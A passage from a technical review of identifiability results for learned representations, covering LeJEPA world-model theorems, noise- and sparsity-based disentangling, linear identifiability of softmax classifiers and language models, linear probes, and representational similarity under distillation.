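The new numbers are also independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, but each depends on both dials. Turning the first dial back to 0.5 moves both new numbers to 0.5. A picture of the dials is an invertible function of either pair, so no collection of pictures can show which pair is the original. The same steps work for any independent continuous variables and any angle of rotation.

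*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023), a review of the field, describes a construction that Darmois published in 1952, which turns any two observed variables into two independent ones while leaving one of the originals unchanged. For height and weight, it can keep height and replace weight with a person's weight percentile among people of the same height. This percentile is independent of height because it is spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, and together with height it determines the data. The same is true of weight and the corresponding height percentile. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) describes the consequence as absurd, since independence alone would let any observed variable count as one of the hidden components.

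In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved a non-identifiability result for disentangled representations, which aim to store one factor per coordinate. For any two or more independent variables with a probability density, infinitely many invertible maps preserve their joint distribution while making every new variable depend on every old one. They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets. Random seeds and training settings seemed to matter more than the method, and they found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels. They note that the theorem covers arbitrary data, while real data may have structure that a suitable learner can exploit.

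Time can supply the structure needed to make a learned state unique. The constructions that show non-identifiability assume that each observation is an independent draw, so only the distribution of single frames matters. Consecutive frames also show how the variables change, and a distorted variable may be harder to predict than the original.

### A Gaussian world

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, turn this idea into a theorem. LeJEPA is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, so it has no decoder, and it doesn't learn a transition law. It trains an encoder to give similar representations to two related observations, such as nearby video frames, while a penalty pushes the distribution of representations towards a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction.

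The theorem assumes that the true state z consists of N independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the next state is

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise of the same kind and ρ lies between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.9, a variable that now equals 1 will next be 0.9 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.44. The noise exactly replaces the variance lost by shrinking, so z′ has the same distribution as z. ρ is also the correlation between a variable's current and next values.

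An unknown invertible function turns each state into an observation. Let h(z) be the representation that the encoder gives to the observation of state z. LeJEPA minimises the alignment loss

L(h) = E‖h(z′) − h(z)‖²,

where E is the average over all pairs. The theorem assumes that the encoder has N outputs and that the penalty has fully succeeded, so h(z) has the same standard Gaussian distribution as z. This rules out collapse. Every coordinate of h then has variance 1, and expanding the square gives

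L(h) = 2N − 2 × (the sum of the correlations between hᵢ(z′) and hᵢ(z)).

Minimising the loss therefore means making the coordinates as predictable as possible from one observation to the next.

Klindt and colleagues measure this predictability by splitting each coordinate into Hermite polynomials. For one variable, the first three are z, (z² − 1)/√2 and (z³ − 3z)/√6. They have mean 0 and variance 1, and they are uncorrelated with each other. Given z, the expected value of z′² − 1 is

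ρ²z² + (1 − ρ²) − 1 = ρ²(z² − 1),

so the quadratic polynomial has correlation ρ² with its next value. A product such as z₁z₂ also has correlation ρ², and in general a polynomial of degree d has correlation ρᵈ. If a coordinate draws a share w₁ of its variance from linear terms, w₂ from quadratic terms and so on, its correlation is

w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + … ≤ ρ.

The two sides are equal only if w₁ = 1, which means that the coordinate is linear.

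The loss is therefore at least 2(1 − ρ)N, and a representation reaches this minimum only if h(z) = Qz for some matrix Q. Because the coordinates of h are uncorrelated and have unit variance, Q must be a rotation or reflection. The theorem does not assume that h is smooth or even continuous, so it also excludes the irregular recodings that preserve a perfect model's predictions.

### The cost of a curved coordinate

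Suppose ρ = 0.9 and one coordinate takes 10% of its variance from the quadratic term. Its correlation is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.891 instead of 0.9, which adds 2 × 0.009 = 0.018 to the loss. The minimum for one coordinate is 0.2, so the loss rises by 9%.

Klindt and colleagues also prove a bound that works backwards from the loss. If the loss exceeds its minimum by δ, the nonlinear share of the variance, added over all coordinates, is at most

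D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ)).

Here D = 0.018/0.18 = 0.1, which equals the true share. Quadratic terms are the worst case because they add the least loss of any nonlinear terms for a given share. If cubic terms had caused the same extra loss, their share would be only about 0.053.

The nonlinear share is not the whole error, because the linear part may also be slightly stretched. If the covariance matrix of h differs from the identity by at most ε, some rotation or reflection Q satisfies

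E‖h(z) − Qz‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)².

In the example ε = 0, so the bound is 0.11, and the actual error is about 0.103. The curved coordinate isn't exactly Gaussian, so the exact constraint would exclude it, but this bound needs only approximate whitening.

The formula for D also shows how much the theorem depends on noise, which makes a curved function of the state less predictable than a linear one. A quadratic share w adds 2wρ(1 − ρ) to the loss, and this penalty shrinks to zero as ρ approaches 1. At ρ = 1 the state never changes, so every encoder has zero alignment loss. A flexible transition law does not help when the true law is deterministic, because the model can then predict perfectly in any coordinates, as Huang's result on recoding such models shows.

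### Why the latent variables must be Gaussian

Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse for a wider class of worlds, in which the variables are independent and evolve separately, their distribution does not change over time, and each next value is a function of the current one plus independent noise. If every whitened representation with the lowest loss in such a world is a linear function of the state, then the state is Gaussian.

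The reason lies in the most predictable function of each variable. For a variable with density p that changes continuously under noise of constant strength, the functions φ that keep their shape in expectation satisfy

φ″ + (log p)′φ′ = −λφ

in suitable units of time, and the one with the smallest positive λ is the most predictable. It always increases or always decreases, so it preserves the variable's order. For it to be linear, say φ = az + b, the first term must vanish, leaving a(log p)′ = −λ(az + b). The slope of log p is then a straight line, so log p is a downward parabola and p is Gaussian.

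A particle that moves randomly between two walls shows what happens otherwise. Its position z is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The walls put this case slightly outside the theorem's class, but the equation still applies between them, and the most predictable function of z is cos(πz). A coordinate that stores cos(πz) squeezes together positions near either wall and spreads out those in the middle.

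The converse applies only to this objective, so non-Gaussian variables may still be recoverable by other means. It is also the opposite of the result for linear independent component analysis, which cannot separate Gaussian variables.

### Experiments inside and outside the assumptions

Klindt and colleagues first tested pairs of Gaussian variables after four kinds of nonlinear distortion. One distortion rotates each state by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin. This twists the plane into a spiral but leaves the distribution Gaussian, so a penalty on the distribution alone could not undo it. With the alignment loss, the networks recovered the original variables up to rotation in every case. The representation collapsed when the Gaussian penalty had half the total weight, and recovery was best when the penalty's weight was low and ρ was high.

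They then increased the number of variables from 2 to 4,096. With up to 2,048 variables, a linear function of the representation explained more than 99.9% of the variance of the true variables, both with LeJEPA's penalty and with a simpler one on variances and covariances. With 4,096, LeJEPA's figure fell to 66%, but it returned to 99.9% when they increased the training batch size from 256 to 1,024 examples. With a third method, the contrastive objective InfoNCE, the figure was only about 73% in the largest cases. A linear function of the raw observations already explained between 73% and 78% of the variance. They matched the encoder's architecture to the distortion, which isolates the effect of the objective but makes the task easier than it would be with an unknown camera.

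Performance was much more mixed outside the assumptions. The clearest example is a simulated two-jointed arm, seen in images, whose state is its two joint angles. When the researchers drew the angles from the Gaussian world, linear recovery rose from 67% at ρ = 0.3 to 95% at ρ = 0.99. When they took the angles from the movements of a trained control policy, a linear function of the true angles never explained more than half the variance of the representation. These movements broke several assumptions at once, because the angles weren't Gaussian, one was more predictable than the other, and they could wrap around.

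The number of encoder outputs can also differ from the number of true variables. With eight true variables and fewer than eight outputs, the encoder kept some directions almost intact and lost the others. With more than eight outputs, recovery stopped improving. Adding a transition law made little difference in another test with eight variables, where recovery was 98.9% without one, 98.7% with a linear one and 98.8% with a neural network. The learned linear law was very close to multiplication by ρ, as the theorem predicts.

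The true latent variables of natural photographs are unknown, so the researchers measured how well a linear classifier could predict nine annotated factors from the representation. Mean accuracy was 0.677 for LeJEPA and 0.589 for DINO, another self-supervised method trained on the same images. This supports LeJEPA as a method but provides little evidence about the theorem, since annotated factors can be easy to predict from a representation even when the true latent variables are not Gaussian.

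The theorem is useful for planning because a planner whose objective depends only on quantities that rotation preserves, such as distances, chooses the same actions in the learned coordinates as in the true ones. For the simulated arm, a straight line in the Gaussian encoder's representation corresponded to a nearly straight path in joint angles, and following it was close to optimal. The encoder trained on the policy's movements produced curved paths that were further from optimal.

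### When one variable is easier to predict than another

In the Gaussian world, every variable has the same ρ, and the proof depends on this. Suppose instead that z₁ has correlation 0.95 with its next value and z₂ has correlation 0.8. The quadratic function (z₁² − 1)/√2 then has correlation 0.95² = 0.9025 with its own next value, so it is more predictable than z₂.

If the objective requires only whitening, the best encoder with two outputs returns z₁ and this quadratic function, and discards z₂. Its correlations add up to 1.8525, compared with 1.75 for the true variables. The two outputs are uncorrelated even though the first determines the second. Requiring the outputs to be jointly Gaussian excludes this pair, but the Hermite argument does not prove that the best representation is linear for these correlations. It does prove this if the smallest correlation exceeds the square of the largest,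 as with 0.85 and 0.9, since 0.9² = 0.81.

The arm data are consistent with this. For frames two steps apart, the joint angles had correlations of 0.999 and 0.996. The condition fails because 0.999² is about 0.998, which is greater than 0.996. A linear function of the representation explained 73% of the variance of the first angle but only 1% of that of the second. For frames 64 steps apart, the correlations were 0.915 and 0.863, which satisfy the condition. A linear function then explained 55% of the variance of the first angle and 77% of that of the second. This pattern is only suggestive, because the same data break other assumptions, and both angles were recovered fairly well at eight steps, where the condition narrowly fails.

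Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, state the condition as a margin. Let R be the covariance matrix of the part of the next state that a perfect model could predict. Its eigenvalues λ are squared correlations, and the margin is

λ_min − λ_max².

It is positive exactly when the smallest correlation exceeds the square of the largest. If the largest is 0.95 and the smallest is 0.8, it is 0.64 − 0.81 = −0.17. If they are 0.9 and 0.85, it is 0.72 − 0.66 = 0.06.

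A positive margin guarantees recovery. When Zhang and colleagues varied the margin, the error changed smoothly as the margin passed through zero. They note that this indicates a positive margin is not necessary for recovery.

It helps if the correlations differ somewhat. If the variables evolve separately, the correlations are the eigenvalues of the law for the expected next state. When these all differ and the representation is known to be linear, the eigenvectors identify the original variables up to order and sign, whereas equal eigenvalues would leave every rotation undetected. The 2023 review lists differences in how variables correlate over time as one of the classical ways to separate linear mixtures. The most favourable case therefore has correlations that all differ but are close enough to keep the margin positive.

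### Worlds that respond to actions

Zhang and colleagues study a state that also depends on actions, such as a robot's motor commands. The true law is

next state = Az + Ba + noise,

where a is the action and A and B are unknown matrices. States, actions and noise are Gaussian. The model has an encoder and a transition law that receives the action, and training minimises the error in the predicted representation while keeping the representation Gaussian. Unlike the alignment loss, this loss allows the model to learn any continuous law.

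If the margin is positive, every best encoder stores Qz for some rotation or reflection Q. Recovering the effect of every action also requires the actions to vary independently of the state. If a robot always chooses a = Kz for some fixed matrix K, its state follows A + BK, and A and B can't be determined separately from the data. A model may predict all the robot's usual movements correctly but be wrong about the effect of any other action.

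In theory, a little variation in the actions removes this ambiguity, but in practice a little is not enough. Suppose that, in any given state, random exploration gives the actions a variance of σ² in every direction. Zhang and colleagues construct a model whose squared error is δ on the usual actions but δ/σ² on more varied ones, which is 100 times as large when σ = 0.1. In their experiments, models trained with little exploration made accurate predictions for familiar actions but poor ones for unfamiliar actions, and planners that used these models missed their targets. Both problems diminished as exploration increased.

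### Noise as a ruler

Uniqueness does not require a Gaussian state or a linear law if the noise has the same distribution everywhere. Suppose the halving dot also receives a random push at each step, with a standard deviation of 0.1 centimetres at every distance z from the wall, and stays well away from the wall. The noise has the same size throughout if the model stores z, but if it stores log₂ z, the standard deviation is about 0.018 when the dot is near 8 centimetres and 0.144 when it is near 1 centimetre. A model that assumes noise of constant size therefore fits better with z.

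*Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning Performs Non-Linear System Identification* (González Laiz, Schmidt and Schneider, 2024) uses this in a contrastive objective, which trains a model to pick the true next observation from a set of candidates. The model encodes the current observation, applies a learned transition law to predict the next state, and scores each candidate by its squared distance from that prediction. The score also corrects for states that are common overall, though in the paper's tests this correction could usually be left out.

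With unlimited data, the best score matches the logarithm of each candidate's probability. If the noise is Gaussian, this logarithm falls with the squared distance between the candidate's true state and the expected one. Learned distances must therefore match true distances, measured in units of the noise, so the learned state must be an affine map of the true state. The true law may be any invertible function, and the model recovers it up to the same affine map. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, the map can only rotate, reflect, shift and uniformly rescale the state.

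The transition law in the model is essential. González Laiz and colleagues simulated a million steps of a state rotating in three dimensions and observed it through a random neural network. With a linear law in the model, a linear map recovered 99.0% of the variance of the true state. Without a law, it recovered 73.6% on average, and results varied widely between runs. One exception was the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic system, where a model without a law reached 99.7% when the time steps were small and the noise was large. The state then moved so little between observations that predicting no change was nearly right.

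### Noise that changes between environments

Constant noise determines distances in the latent space but not its axes. *Disentangling Continuous-Time Latent Dynamics* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds the axes by comparing two environments that share a law of motion but have different noise, such as the same bridge in calm and turbulent wind. Each latent variable receives independent noise, and the ratio of its noise variances in the two environments must differ from every other variable's ratio.

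Suppose two variables have independent noise, each with variance 1, in calm air. A change of coordinates with Jacobian J turns the noise covariance Σ into JΣJᵀ. If the new variables also have independent noise of variance 1, then JJᵀ is the identity, so J is a rotation or reflection at every state. A smooth map with this property preserves all distances, so it is a rigid motion of the whole space. Now suppose the variances become 4 and 9 in turbulent air. Rotating by 45 degrees, for example, would give the new variables correlated noise, which violates the assumptions. Only reordering, changes of sign and shifts remain. If both variances became 4, every rotation would still be possible.

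The noise variances are generally unknown, so the scale of each variable is also undetermined. The law of motion can be nonlinear, and every variable can depend on all the others.

Wang and colleagues tested when uniqueness holds by simulating five variables with a nonlinear law. After they matched each learned variable to a true one, the average correlation was 0.998 when the variance ratios differed, 0.75 when they were equal and 0.73 with a single environment. They also applied the method to 16 acceleration sensors on Norway's Hardanger Bridge, defining the environments by turbulence at similar wind speeds. Learned variables from different training runs had an average correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.66 when the environments were merged into one and 0.60 when the turbulence labels were shuffled. The bridge's true latent variables are unknown, so the researchers could check whether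 the runs agreed but not whether they were correct.

Other outside information, such as time or control inputs, can play a similar role. In *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations*, Sandilya, Liston and Grosenick (2026) add a small trainable map to a frozen image-generating model and use signals of this kind that change the distribution of the latent variables. If these changes are varied enough and the training procedure satisfies the conditions of earlier theorems, the map recovers the variables, except that their order is arbitrary and each may be transformed by its own invertible function. They caution that ordinary contrastive training, which only pulls similar examples together, does not meet those conditions.

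### Using what each variable affects

*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) starts from a representation that is already correct up to rotation, as LeJEPA's is in a Gaussian world. All the variables in that world are equally predictable, so neither their distribution nor their motion can be used to find the rotation. DSReg instead uses which observed quantities each variable affects.

Suppose one latent variable affects only the first of two sensors and another affects only the second, making two effects in total. After a 45-degree rotation, each new variable affects both sensors, making four. DSReg searches for the rotation with the fewest effects. Sparsity is uninformative when any recoding is possible, but here the LeJEPA theorem has already reduced the choice to rotations and reflections.

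Zheng and colleagues prove that the search recovers each variable up to order and sign under two conditions. First, no two variables may affect exactly the same set of observed quantities, although one set may contain another. Second, no fixed combination of the variables' effects on any observed quantity may cancel out. A sensor that measures z₁ + z₂ breaks the second condition because the rotated variable (z₁ + z₂)/√2 alone can account for its reading.

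The practical method estimates the effects by local linear regression, then minimises the sum of their absolute values, which is easier than minimising their number. In simulations, it recovered individual variables almost perfectly whenever they affected different sets of quantities. When two variables affected the same set, it recovered the plane containing them but not the variables themselves, as the theory predicts. With encoders trained on rendered images, it matched the best rotation the researchers could find using the true labels. They have not yet tested it on a physical robot.

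Zheng and colleagues' first condition can fail in simple cases when the observed quantities are pixels, although they consider it mild and suggest that real variables might never have identical effects. For example, the horizontal and vertical positions of a dot that can move anywhere in the frame both affect every pixel, so the theorem does not guarantee that DSReg will separate them.

### Which assumptions the data can test

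| Result | Main assumptions | Left undetermined | What can be tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klindt and colleagues | Gaussian variables, equally predictable | Rotation or reflection | Distribution and predictability of the learned coordinates |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gaussian state, linear law, positive margin, varied actions | Rotation or reflection | Variation of the actions at similar observations; margin in the learned coordinates |
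| González Laiz and colleagues | Invertible law, constant Gaussian noise | Affine map | Whether prediction errors look alike at every learned state |
| Wang and colleagues | Shared law, independent noise, distinct variance ratios | Order, scale and shift | Variance ratios in the learned coordinates |
| Zheng and colleagues | Correct up to rotation, distinct sets of effects, no cancellation | Order and sign | Whether the estimated sets of effects differ |

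Nearly all these tests use the learned coordinates, because the true ones are hidden. A failed test is informative, but it may mean only that training has not reached the lowest loss. A passed test shows that the world has a description with the assumed property, and the theorem then limits how many such descriptions there can be. Neither the test nor the theorem shows that the quantities a physicist cares about have that property. Klindt and colleagues, who assume Gaussian latent variables, acknowledge that observations alone cannot show whether the real ones are Gaussian.

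For the noisy halving dot, the choice between distance and its logarithm depends on this untestable step. If the random pushes have the same size in centimetres everywhere, the contrastive theorem leads to z. If each push changes the distance by a random percentage, the noise has constant size in log₂ z, and the same theorem leads to the logarithm. In both cases the prediction errors look the same at every learned state, and the video doesn't show whether the model has stored the distance or its logarithm.

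## How far predictions determine the representations of classifiers and language models

The theorems about latent variables in predictive world models depend on how the data are generated. Another group of theorems, which covers most classifiers and language models, depends mainly on the form of the network's last layer. If two of these networks have enough labels and give exactly the same probabilities, their final representations differ by at most an invertible linear map.

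### The last layer

A classifier takes an input x and gives a probability to each possible label y. For a language model, x is the text so far and y is the next token, which is a word or part of one. In both cases the probability usually has the form

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all labels y′. The embedding f(x) is a list of M numbers, which all the layers before the last one compute from the input. The unembedding g(y) is another list of M numbers, one list for each label. Their dot product is the label's score, or logit. Suppose f(x) = (1, 2) and the unembeddings are (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "dog" and (0, 0) for "bird". The scores are 1, 2 and 0, which give probabilities of 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09.

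Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, show that this form covers GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT as well as ordinary classifiers. They then prove that equal probabilities force a linear relation between embeddings:

1. Pick a reference label y₀. The denominators cancel in a ratio of probabilities, so log [p(y | x)/p(y₀ | x)] = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).
2. Let a second model, f′ and g′, give the same probabilities. Then f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀)) for every input and label.
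3. Write this equation for M different labels, and make the M differences the columns of two matrices, L and L′. The equations become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).
4. If L is invertible, f(x) = Af′(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ. The matrix A is the same for every input, because L and L′ depend only on the labels.
5. Putting this back into step 2 gives g(y) − g(y₀) = (Aᵀ)⁻¹(g′(y) − g′(y₀)), so the unembeddings change to compensate.

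The proof needs a diversity condition with two parts. The differences between unembeddings must span all M dimensions, since otherwise no choice of labels makes L invertible. The embeddings must also span all M dimensions, which ensures that A is invertible.

Unlike a flexible decoder, the last layer here can only take dot products, so it can only undo linear recodings.

The theorem does not make the shared coordinates the natural ones. Suppose each frame of the halving dot carries a random label, "near" or "far", with odds of 1 to its distance z. The labels are equally likely at 1 centimetre, and "near" has a probability of 20% at 4 centimetres. A classifier with one internal number must satisfy

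f(x)(g(near) − g(far)) = −log z,

so every perfect classifier stores a multiple of log z. If the odds were 1 to eᶻ, every perfect classifier would store a multiple of z. The runs agree with one another in both cases, but the way the labels depend on the distance decides which coordinate they agree on.

Roeder and colleagues checked the theorem with canonical correlation, which finds the linear combinations of two networks' internal numbers that correlate most strongly. The average correlation is 1 if an invertible linear map relates the two representations. For two small classifiers with 18 labels and two internal numbers, the average rose to its maximum after about 4,000 training steps. For networks trained on the harder task of matching the top and bottom halves of photographs, it increased with the amount of data and the size of the network.

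### Three labels and ten dimensions

K labels give at most K − 1 independent differences, because one label has to serve as the reference. The diversity condition therefore requires at least M + 1 labels.

A classifier with three labels and ten internal numbers has only two independent differences, g(cat) − g(bird) and g(dog) − g(bird). After a suitable linear recoding, the first internal number is log [p(cat)/p(bird)] and the second is log [p(dog)/p(bird)]. For a photograph with probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for bird, these are log 7 ≈ 1.95 and log 2 ≈ 0.69. The other eight numbers have no effect on any score.

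One network could set those eight numbers to zero. Another could fill them with curved functions of the first two numbers, such as 1.95² ≈ 3.8, and a third could store the photograph's brightness and the colour of its background. All three make the same predictions. The first network's embeddings lie in a plane, so no linear map can turn them into those of the second or third, which span more dimensions. The predictions don't determine distances between embeddings either. Two photographs with the same three probabilities have identical embeddings in the first network but may be arbitrarily far apart in the third.

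So the predictions determine two of the ten dimensions, up to an invertible 2 × 2 matrix, and leave the other eight free. A penalty on large weights or activations might shrink the unused dimensions to zero, as it does in linear networks.

Language models have far more labels. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and an embedding of roughly a thousand numbers, so it can easily satisfy the condition. Even with enough labels, the unembeddings might not span the space, but Roeder and colleagues point out that randomly chosen vectors would span it with probability one.

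### Properties that hold in all models or in none

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, remove the diversity condition. Let F be the span of the embeddings and G the span of the differences between unembeddings. Projecting G onto F gives a subspace 𝓜, and only the component of an embedding in 𝓜 affects the probabilities. The unembeddings have a corresponding subspace 𝓝.

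They prove that two models give the same probabilities exactly when matching invertible linear maps relate these effective parts. The rest of each embedding can differ in any way, including nonlinearly. The two models may also have different numbers of dimensions, which the earlier theorem did not allow. The dimension of 𝓜 depends only on the probabilities, so in the three-label example it is 2 whether the network has two internal numbers or ten.

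Marconato and colleagues use this result to ask why so many language models have linear structure. One example of such structure is a linear probe for a query about a text, such as "Is the text written in English?" for the text "All roads lead to Rome". In their definition, the probe exists if a linear function of the text's embedding, with its scores converted to probabilities in the usual way, gives the model's own probabilities of answering "yes" or "no" when the query follows the text. The usual test instead compares the probe's output with correct answers supplied by people.

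They derive such probes from a stronger property called relational linearity. A model has this property for a query if, as far as the relevant answers are concerned, the embedding of the text and query together is a linear function of the embedding of the text alone, plus a constant. They prove that if the property involves only the effective parts of the embeddings and unembeddings, either all models with the same probabilities have it or none do. The diversity condition guarantees that only these parts are involved. Without it, the property might depend on a part of the embedding that could be nonlinearly distorted in another model with the same predictions.

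Parallel directions are less secure. In many models the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". Within 𝓝, this is equivalent to a statement about predictions: after any text s,

log [p(easy | s)/p(easiest | s)] = β log [p(lucky | s)/p(luckiest | s)]

for some fixed non-zero β. Outside 𝓝, the two steps can point in unrelated directions.

Researchers nevertheless often find parallel steps when they plot the directions in which a model's vectors vary most. Marconato and colleagues note that large distortions outside the effective parts would dominate such plots, so the distortions must be small in these models. This may be because the models satisfy the diversity condition, or because the architecture and training algorithm favour orderly solutions. The theorem does not distinguish between these explanations.

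It also assumes that the networks' predictions are exactly equal. Networks with enough capacity would meet this condition if they all matched the true distribution of text. But some sequences may never occur in real text, and the formula for p(y | x) never gives a probability of exactly zero, so an exact match may be impossible.

### What a linear probe can establish

A linear probe computes w·f(x) + b from an embedding, and researchers choose w and b so that the result predicts some concept, such as whether a sentence is true. If the diversity condition holds, the columns of L span the whole space, so w = Lc for some list of weights c. Substituting this into the probe gives

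w·f(x) = c₁ log [p(y₁ | x)/p(y₀ | x)] + … + c_M log [p(y_M | x)/p(y₀ | x)].

A probe on the final layer is therefore a weighted sum of the model's own log-probability ratios. Any other model with the same probabilities has a probe, with direction L′c, that gives exactly the same output. If the concept is found in one of these models, it is linearly represented in all of them, because the finding depends on the predictions rather than the coordinates that one training run produced.

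If the condition fails, the probe may be detecting information that has no effect on the output. In the three-label example, a probe could recover brightness perfectly from the third network and fail on the first. Repeating the probe on the effective part of the embedding would show whether the information it detects affects the output.

Even when the condition holds, a probe can succeed by memorising which words occur, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out in its review of earlier work. Researchers check for this with control tasks, which give each word a random label. If the probe learns the random labels just as well, its success with the real concept is weak evidence. The review also stresses that a model may not use information that a probe can decode. To test this, researchers remove the probe's direction from the representation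 and measure how the model's behaviour changes.

Linear probes can also succeed because a representation has many dimensions. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) cites theoretical work predicting that trained and random networks approach equivalence for linear decoding as the number of dimensions grows. A probe's accuracy is therefore more informative when compared with the accuracy of a probe on an untrained network of the same size.

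A failed probe can be misleading too, because the result depends on how the researcher defines the concept. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a network trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62–75% accurate, but probes for whether it held the current player's piece or the opponent's reached 99%. The network stored the board linearly, but relative to the player whose turn it was.

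### Nearly equal predictions

Separately trained networks never give exactly the same probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, ask whether nearly equal probabilities give nearly equivalent embeddings. They first measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = the average over inputs of Σ p(y | x) log [p(y | x)/p′(y | x)].

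If the data come from the first model's distribution, this is the amount by which the second model's expected loss exceeds the minimum.

A small KL divergence between two models' predictions guarantees little about how similar their representations are. Suppose both models are almost certain that a photograph shows a truck. The first gives "car" a probability of 10⁻⁶ and "ship" 10⁻⁹, and the second does the reverse. The KL divergence for this photograph is only about 0.000007, because both alternatives are so unlikely. But log [p(car)/p(ship)] is 6.9 in the first model and −6.9 in the second, and the proof of linear identifiability relies on these ratios.

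Nielsen and colleagues turn this into a general construction. The first model's unembeddings all have length ρ and point in different directions, and each input's embedding lies closest to the unembedding of its own label. The second model shuffles the labels among these directions and moves each embedding along with its label. Increasing ρ makes both models more confident, so the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. The embeddings themselves don't change, and for a suitable shuffle no linear map relates them. Simulated models show the effect:

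| Length ρ | KL divergence | Average canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The problem is especially severe when each input has only one correct label. The loss can approach zero but never reach it, because the formula never gives a label a probability of exactly 1. No weights minimise the loss, so there are no minimisers to which the exact theorem could apply. Two models can come arbitrarily close to zero loss with unrelated embeddings.

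Nielsen and colleagues found something similar when they trained classifiers that represent each image with two numbers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Trucks lay between cars and ships in one run, and between cars and horses in another. The test losses were almost identical, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the average canonical correlation between the representations was only 0.55. However, the KL divergence between the two models was about 1.1, so their predictions were not nearly equal.

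### Distances that control the representation

Nielsen and colleagues then define a distance that gives enough weight to unlikely labels. For each label, it takes the standard deviation of the difference between the two models' log-probabilities, after scaling them by how much the label's log-probability ratio varies across inputs. It makes a similar comparison across labels for each chosen input. The distance is the largest of these values, together with two terms that compare the scales themselves and have very little weight in the experiments.

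If this distance is at most ε, the measure of dissimilarity between representations is at most 2Mε. The measure is zero when the representations match after suitable linear maps, and the bound is informative only when it is below 1. With two internal numbers (M = 2), this requires ε to be below 0.25. The two CIFAR-10 models were about 1.55 apart, so the bound was about 6.2 and did not limit how dissimilar their representations could be.

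The distance was still a useful measurement. Nielsen and colleagues trained 20 networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units per layer, on an artificial task with two-dimensional inputs, and kept those with over 90% accuracy. Wider networks were closer together by this distance and had more similar representations. The theorem does not explain why width has this effect.

A simpler distance appears in a follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*. It subtracts the average score from each model's list of scores, then takes the root-mean-square distance between the two lists over all inputs. For the truck photograph, this logit distance is about 9.8. If d is the logit distance, the average canonical correlation between the embeddings is at least

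1 − d²/(Mμ),

where μ is the variance of the scores in the least variable of the M directions that the embeddings can produce. Similar scores therefore guarantee similar embeddings, unless the scores barely vary in some direction.

The follow-up also quantifies how little the KL divergence guarantees. If every label has a probability of at least τ in both models, and τ is below 1/3, then

d² ≤ (4 (log τ)²/τ) × KL.

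With 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 23 million. Even a divergence of 0.001 would limit d² only to about 23,000.

This affects distillation, in which a student network learns to copy a teacher's predictions. Nielsen and colleagues trained teachers on artificial images of birds to recognise 33 classes and 33 attributes, such as the colour of the crest. The teachers predicted the attributes using a linear function of ten internal numbers. The researchers then trained students on the teachers' class predictions and used linear probes to test whether the students' embeddings still contained the attributes.

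| Network | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Average canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student trained on absolute differences in scores | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student trained on squared differences in scores | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

Guessing would give an attribute accuracy of about 0.03, so the student trained on KL divergence lost nearly all information about the attributes, although it classified the birds as well as its teacher. A probe that works on a teacher may therefore fail on a student that classifies equally well. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the distance, because the other two students also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence. Nielsen and colleagues have not yet repeated the experiment with language models. They also warn that a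 student trained to copy the scores of very unlikely labels may copy noise.

Their theory does not explain why networks trained with the usual loss often develop linearly similar embeddings, even though a small KL divergence does not require this. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that the early phase of training may be one cause.

### Earlier layers

All these theorems about probabilities concern the final embedding, which a linear map turns into scores. They don't apply to earlier layers, because later layers can undo a nonlinear recoding. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the final representations were much more strongly correlated between models than those of three earlier layers.

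Many probing results come from layers that the theorems don't cover. The Othello probes reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. The survey also reports a study in which probes for traits such as truthfulness and sycophancy worked best at the 15th layer of a 28-layer language model. Even if all models with the same predictions share the linear properties of their final layers, these findings could be specific to the models studied.

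Nelson and colleagues partly extend this result. Suppose that training determines a network's outputs, and that the layers after a given point change small distances by at most a factor of 1 + L in either direction. The representation at that point is then the same in every run, up to a rigid motion and an error proportional to √(2L + L²). This square root is 0.14 when L = 0.01 and 0.46 when L = 0.1, so the error is small only if the later layers preserve distances very closely. Layers that merge different internal states into one output cannot satisfy the condition for any L. Nelson and colleagues note that several common training techniques push networks towards preserving distances, but that the condition is hard to test in a real network.

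## What networks trained on simple systems turn out to represent

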